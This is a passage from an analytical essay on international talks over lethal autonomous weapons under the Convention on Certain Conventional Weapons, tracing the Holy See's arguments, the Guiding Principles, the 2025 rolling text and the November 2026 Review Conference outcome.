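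The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American organisation that campaigns for a treaty, replies that negotiators need not start with a definition. Negotiators of the cluster munitions convention left the definition until the end, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention while still disagreeing about which agents and toxins counted as weapons-grade. The cluster munitions example is good, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out of those negotiations, which made agreement easier. The biological weapons example is less reassuring, because that convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Negotiators can postpone a definition, but a treaty that never settles what it forbids will be difficult to enforce.

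Acheson's simpler explanation is that these governments resisted because they were already paying for such weapons and wanted to keep their options open. That motive would not make their legal argument wrong, but the argument would be more persuasive if they had said what evidence would convince them that new rules were needed.

### Weak wording and weak legal force

On 15 August, Human Rights Watch (2019) called the measures in the draft conclusions and recommendations "inadequate and insufficient", almost the same words the Holy See had used about the revised mines protocol in 1997. Human Rights Watch also said that the draft ignored the majority's will to create new law. Many governments in that majority favoured some new law without supporting a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) lists only thirty countries that wanted a prohibition, including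 the Holy See, Austria, Brazil and Pakistan. China is on the list with an asterisk because it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development.

Moyes, writing for Article 36, makes more specific criticisms of the text, several of which don't concern its legal force. Under Principle (c), states should consider the "operational context" when deciding how much human involvement a weapon needs. Moyes points out that this could mean the circumstances of a particular attack or merely that the weapon will be used at sea. Knowing only that it will be used at sea gives a commander almost no information about who might be hit.

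Principle (h) suggests using the new technologies to help uphold the law. Moyes objects that commanders can already comply, since they can always call off an attack or not launch it. Weapons with better sensors might reduce the risk to civilians, but the states that promote (h) do not admit that their forces currently have a problem with compliance. The principle therefore does not identify the problem the technology is supposed to fix, so nobody can check whether it has worked.

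Moyes worries most about gradual change. As armies get used to autonomous weapons, they may come to expect less of the individual commander and rely more on the approvals, tests and procedures around the weapon. Responsibility could spread so thinly that no one holds it. Moyes sees signs of this in British and Australian working papers that describe human control as many bureaucratic steps. Principle (b) might even encourage the change, because under it states should consider responsibility "across the entire life cycle", but it doesn't specify who must hold how much of it. The Holy See's insistence on a human decision in each killing would give armies a fixed standard, but would also forbid much that they want to do.

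Moyes finds unexpected promise in principle (g), on risk assessment. Its wording is loose enough that states could read it as covering the cumulative harm a type of weapon does over many attacks, which IHL does not capture well.

These weaknesses complicate the demand for binding law. Algeria called for a legal foundation for the principles, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), and described a legally binding instrument as the "strongest and most favored option". But if the parties had turned the eleven principles into a protocol without changing a word, a state would have a legal duty to consider a range of factors, and it could fulfil that duty by considering them and carrying on as before. The Holy See therefore needs a rule with different content as well as binding force. Its opponents could reply that a precise non-binding standard might do more good than a vague treaty. Blanchard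 and Goussac found that governments weigh many such options in private, while the public debate makes it look as if their only choice is whether to negotiate a treaty.

### If the military powers stay out

If a treaty banned weapons able to choose human targets, a state that joined it could be breaking the law as soon as it built a drone to circle for hours and pick out people to attack. Other parties to the treaty could demand that the state stop, and their companies might no longer be able to sell it parts.

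Some benefits of binding rules do not depend on sharing the Holy See's moral views. The ICRC (2026) argues that new binding rules would give developers clarity, avoid costly redesigns, reduce legal risks and promote shared standards across countries. An engineer cannot learn from principle (c) whether an operator must approve each strike, but a treaty could specify this. The ICRC wants to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons.

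A ban can also stigmatize a weapon among governments outside the treaty. The United States never joined the 1997 landmine ban but hardly used anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. In November 2024, however, it decided to send some to Ukraine, so stigma seems to restrain governments only until they think they badly need the weapon.

A prohibition may restrain governments less with autonomous weapons than with mines, which are easy to recognise. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and the difference may be a software setting that its owner can change overnight. Other governments would struggle to verify compliance, which is probably the most serious practical objection to a prohibition.

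The Holy See's proposals of December 2021 do little to meet it. Putzer suggested an international organisation for artificial intelligence, which would help all states take part in "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". The wording closely follows Article IV of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Article III of that treaty also requires inspections, but Zengarini's report of the speech mentions no equivalent. The proposed organisation would reassure states that worry about losing access to peaceful technology, one of the concerns behind principle (j). Moyes dismissed the fear that regulation would hold back civilian technology, since the ban on blinding lasers had not done so, but thought the worry about access might be more reasonable.

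The other great difficulty with a treaty is who would join it. Any party can block a new protocol in the CCW, so Human Rights Watch (2021) urged governments that December to start negotiations elsewhere if the Review Conference would not agree to them. States had negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions treaties outside the CCW. But the countries that join such a treaty may be mostly those that were not going to build the weapons. A member with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty would give up weapons that its neighbour could keep. The Holy See, which has almost no military, would not face that disadvantage.

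The Holy See did not directly address this objection in any reported statement from 2018 to 2021. Its nearest answer concerns cluster munitions. In July 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the cluster munitions convention, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. That September the Holy See (2024) told the remaining parties that disarmament treaties are "also moral commitments to present and future generations" and that respecting them is "not a form of weakness". It added that the parties were legally obliged to try to bring every state into the convention. Applied to autonomous weapons, this position would mean that states should ban them now, keep to the ban even if their rivals do not, and keep pressing those rivals to join.

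This is a good answer if killing without a human decision is wrong in itself, because one army's wrongdoing does not permit another's. It is a much weaker defence of Jurkovič's argument about an arms race. A treaty between Austria, Costa Rica and the Holy See would not slow a race between the United States, Russia and China unless the stigma it created also influenced those three countries, and the Lithuanian vote suggests that frightened governments may abandon even a treaty they have already joined.

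## From the principles to a draft instrument, 2022-2026

Governments that valued the Guiding Principles expected them to lead to further agreement, perhaps including binding rules. Supporters of a treaty worried that states would settle for the principles instead. Both expectations can be checked against the GGE's work since 2023, when the parties asked it to draft parts of a possible agreement.

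### A mandate that left the legal question open

In November 2023 the High Contracting Parties told the GGE to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a decision quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In diplomacy, an "instrument" can be a political declaration or a treaty protocol, and its "elements" are provisions it might contain. A government could therefore help to write that a weapon "is prohibited" without accepting that the provision would ever bind it. The clause about future discussions had given governments the same freedom with the principles in 2019. Russia and the United States would probably not have joined in on other terms, but the wording postponed the question of legal force, on which the Holy See disagreed with them most.

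Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group through thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. He kept a draft called the "rolling text" and revised it as delegations commented. The Holy See commented on it in August 2024. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The December 2025 draft beside the principles

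The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has only one passage in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark disputed wording. The bracketed words open the definition and limit it to the scope of the CCW and the purposes of the text. Under a note at the top, "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any state could still reopen any paragraph despite the apparent near-agreement, and some did.

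Principle (b) changed little. Part V of the draft repeats that accountability cannot pass to machines, and adds that responsibility cannot either and that states, parties to a conflict and individuals keep both. Principle (d) became stricter in one way, since states "must ensure individual accountability", again through a chain of human command. They must also have effective ways of investigating incidents. This partly meets Moyes's worry about thinly spread responsibility. But (d) had covered developing and deploying a weapon as well as using it, and the new duty covers only use.

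Principle (c) changed most. In place of "human-machine interaction", the draft has "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which "is needed" for compliance with the law. So the word "control", which the United States had resisted in 2019, was back. States should ensure it through five kinds of measures:

- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations";
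- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

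The Holy See's 2016 tests of supervision, predictability and a known environment all have counterparts in this list, and the bar on changing mission parameters is close to what Putzer called "consistent" supervision in 2021. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, since the ICRC had recommended similar limits. The last measure refers to "objects", while the usual legal term, "military objectives", includes enemy soldiers, so the measure could mean that these weapons should not target people at all. But it says only "should", and the draft gives its purpose as protecting civilians. None of the five measures requires a person to approve each attack.

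Unlike the principles, the draft contains prohibitions. It bars states from using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, cannot otherwise comply with IHL, or have effects that states cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, but all such use is already unlawful. Because IHL mostly regulates use, the nearest thing to a new rule is that states "shall refrain" from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The draft would still permit a weapon that lawfully kills an enemy combatant whom no person chose to kill, so even as a treaty, the December draft would not have met the Holy See's moral demand.

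### What the GGE cut in September 2026

The GGE officially adopted its final report on Friday 4 September 2026, but the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday because in den Bosch had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a conference run past its last day.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions that most states supported. The final version has no references to design and development, and it covers IHL rather than all international law. It also drops the reference to ethical considerations, a particular loss for the Holy See, which had been asking for ethics to have a place beside law since before the principles existed. Human Rights Watch also lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the deletions.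 Those words are not in the December draft, so either delegations added them in 2026 or Human Rights Watch was comparing the final version with a different draft. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Washington Post reported that the two governments also forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI.

Delegations described other gaps the following week, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed limits on how far a system may modify its mission parameters among the points still missing. On the last day of the GGE, Turkey had been interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters, so the provision closest to Putzer's demand seems to have disappeared, or lost most of its content, within hours of adoption.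 Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes "at last minute".

The phrase about control changed too. American and Turkish delegates now spoke of "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment". France still took the report to mean that humans exercise control over these systems, and Italy said that they might do so "directly or indirectly". The phrase restates the 2019 compromise in better words, and everyone can accept it because it leaves open how closely a human must be involved.

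The definition is an advance, and it is unexpectedly relevant to the Holy See's argument. In den Bosch explained on the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. He also distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category of targets within which the machine decides what to attack. A weapon can still meet the definition when people have set the category. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between a gunner who has judged that particular people may be attacked now and a commander who has approved only a type of target. The GGE uses it to specify which weapons it is discussing, while the Holy See would need it to explain which killings are wrong.

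Turkey stated for the record that every "must" in the report reflected obligations states already had, that control and human judgment set no new legal standard, and that the work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. The group was also cautious in its recommendation, asking the Review Conference to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same wording as in 2019.

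The expectation of growth therefore proved right about content but, so far, wrong about legal force. India told the preparatory meeting that the elements "build upon and concretize" the eleven principles, and the new paragraphs clearly develop (b) and (c). The record supports the fear that the principles would stand in for a treaty less than one might expect. Russia argued that existing law, rather than the principles, made new rules unnecessary, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The closest thing to a substitute for a treaty was India's suggestion that states use the group to compare how they apply the principles and elements at home. Such comparisons would be useful, but governments could continue them for decades without a treaty.

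### The Holy See's paper for the Review Conference

The Holy See submitted a working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the paper has an introduction, a section on human dignity and the "ethical claim" it makes on these weapons, a section on "effective and self-aware human agency", and a final section on the way forward. The middle sections restore what the GGE had cut. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Holy See argues that distinction and proportionality call for "unique and irreplaceable human virtues" that no machine can exercise. This is a shorter version of the 2016 prudence argument, and it has the same weakness wherever it depends on what software cannot yet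 do.

In a newer argument about speed, the Holy See warns that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation". This concern does not depend on any view of dignity, so a general with no interest in theology also has reason to share it.

The paper repeats the appeal in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* to halt the technological arms race, and maintains that disarming a technology is not the same as opposing progress. It also revives the 2021 proposal for an international organisation for artificial intelligence. According to InfoVaticana, this body would supervise the development of such systems, which would go beyond the exchange of information that Putzer had stressed. If that description is accurate, the proposal is a first step towards answering the objection that nobody could verify a ban.

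The paper's main request is for a moratorium on developing and using LAWS while states negotiate, followed by a binding instrument. The Holy See had also called for a moratorium in February, as Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reported. The instrument would prohibit systems that "target human beings", in the wording Catholic Culture quotes, and systems that states can expect to cause human casualties by accident. It would regulate the others.

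### Whether the Holy See now asks for less

On its face, the proposed ban is narrower than the earlier ones. In 2016 the mission argued for prohibiting LAWS as such, and Jurkovič's 2018 appeal, as Catholic News Agency reported it, made no exception for weapons aimed at objects. The change was gradual. In 2024 the Holy See backed the UN Secretary-General's call to prohibit systems "that function without human control or oversight", which already implied that some other systems might be allowed.

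The definition explains part of the difference. In 2018 a reader could take "lethal" to mean weapons for killing people. SIPRI records that in 2025 most states wanted to delete the word, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. The December draft kept it but also covered systems used only to damage objects. Under that definition, a ban on all LAWS would include a gun that shoots down missiles over empty sea, and the mission had shown little interest in banning such guns.

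The proposed ban is also stricter than IHL, which tolerates proportionate harm to civilians. The Holy See's wording would outlaw an autonomous weapon expected to cause any accidental casualties. It is less clear whether the ban covers a drone that circles for hours looking for enemy vehicles. The drone identifies vehicles, not people, but the vehicles have crews, whose deaths in such an attack would hardly be accidental. If "target human beings" excludes attacks on crewed vehicles, armies will say that they were only attacking the tank. If it includes them, the ban covers much of what armies want autonomy for. The Holy See's reasons favour the wider reading, since nobody has recognised the crew's humanity.

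The narrower ban suits the Holy See's argument better than the old one did, because that argument was never about destroying missiles. It also brings the Holy See close to the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the organisation's law blog that calls for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The moratorium fits less well because, read literally, it would stop the development and use of every autonomous weapon, including defences that the later treaty would allow. A country under missile attack could not agree to that even for two years.

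### The conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states wanted to negotiate one from the GGE's text. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. At the preparatory meeting, Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama asked for negotiations, while France favoured them but was ready to accept less. Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for a mandate of several years but took no clear position on its wording. By midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

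Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty and followed the drafting closely, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets. Through Friday night its supporters retreated in stages from a "protocol" to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

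The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, because both weakened the text during the week, but the last refusals he describes were Russian.

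The outcome is a little better than a rollover of the old mandate, since the group must now produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But any party can still block the instrument, and a text that all parties accept may be another declaration. The Holy See (2025) had strongly supported concluding a binding prohibition by 2026, and that deadline has passed. Thöni told AFP that the next task was to separate the weapons that states can ban under IHL from those they can only regulate. The Holy See's paper has the same division but uses a different test. If IHL is the only test, a machine that selects and kills a lawful target will be permitted.

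Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will run until 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere, as they did with landmines. That would divide the majority, because South Africa, which wants negotiations, has warned against moving them out of the CCW. In September Panama pointed to another route, Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. The conference would have to adopt any protocol the way states adopted the convention, by consensus. A majority might therefore be able to start negotiations over Russia's objection, but it could not adopt a protocol while Russia objected.
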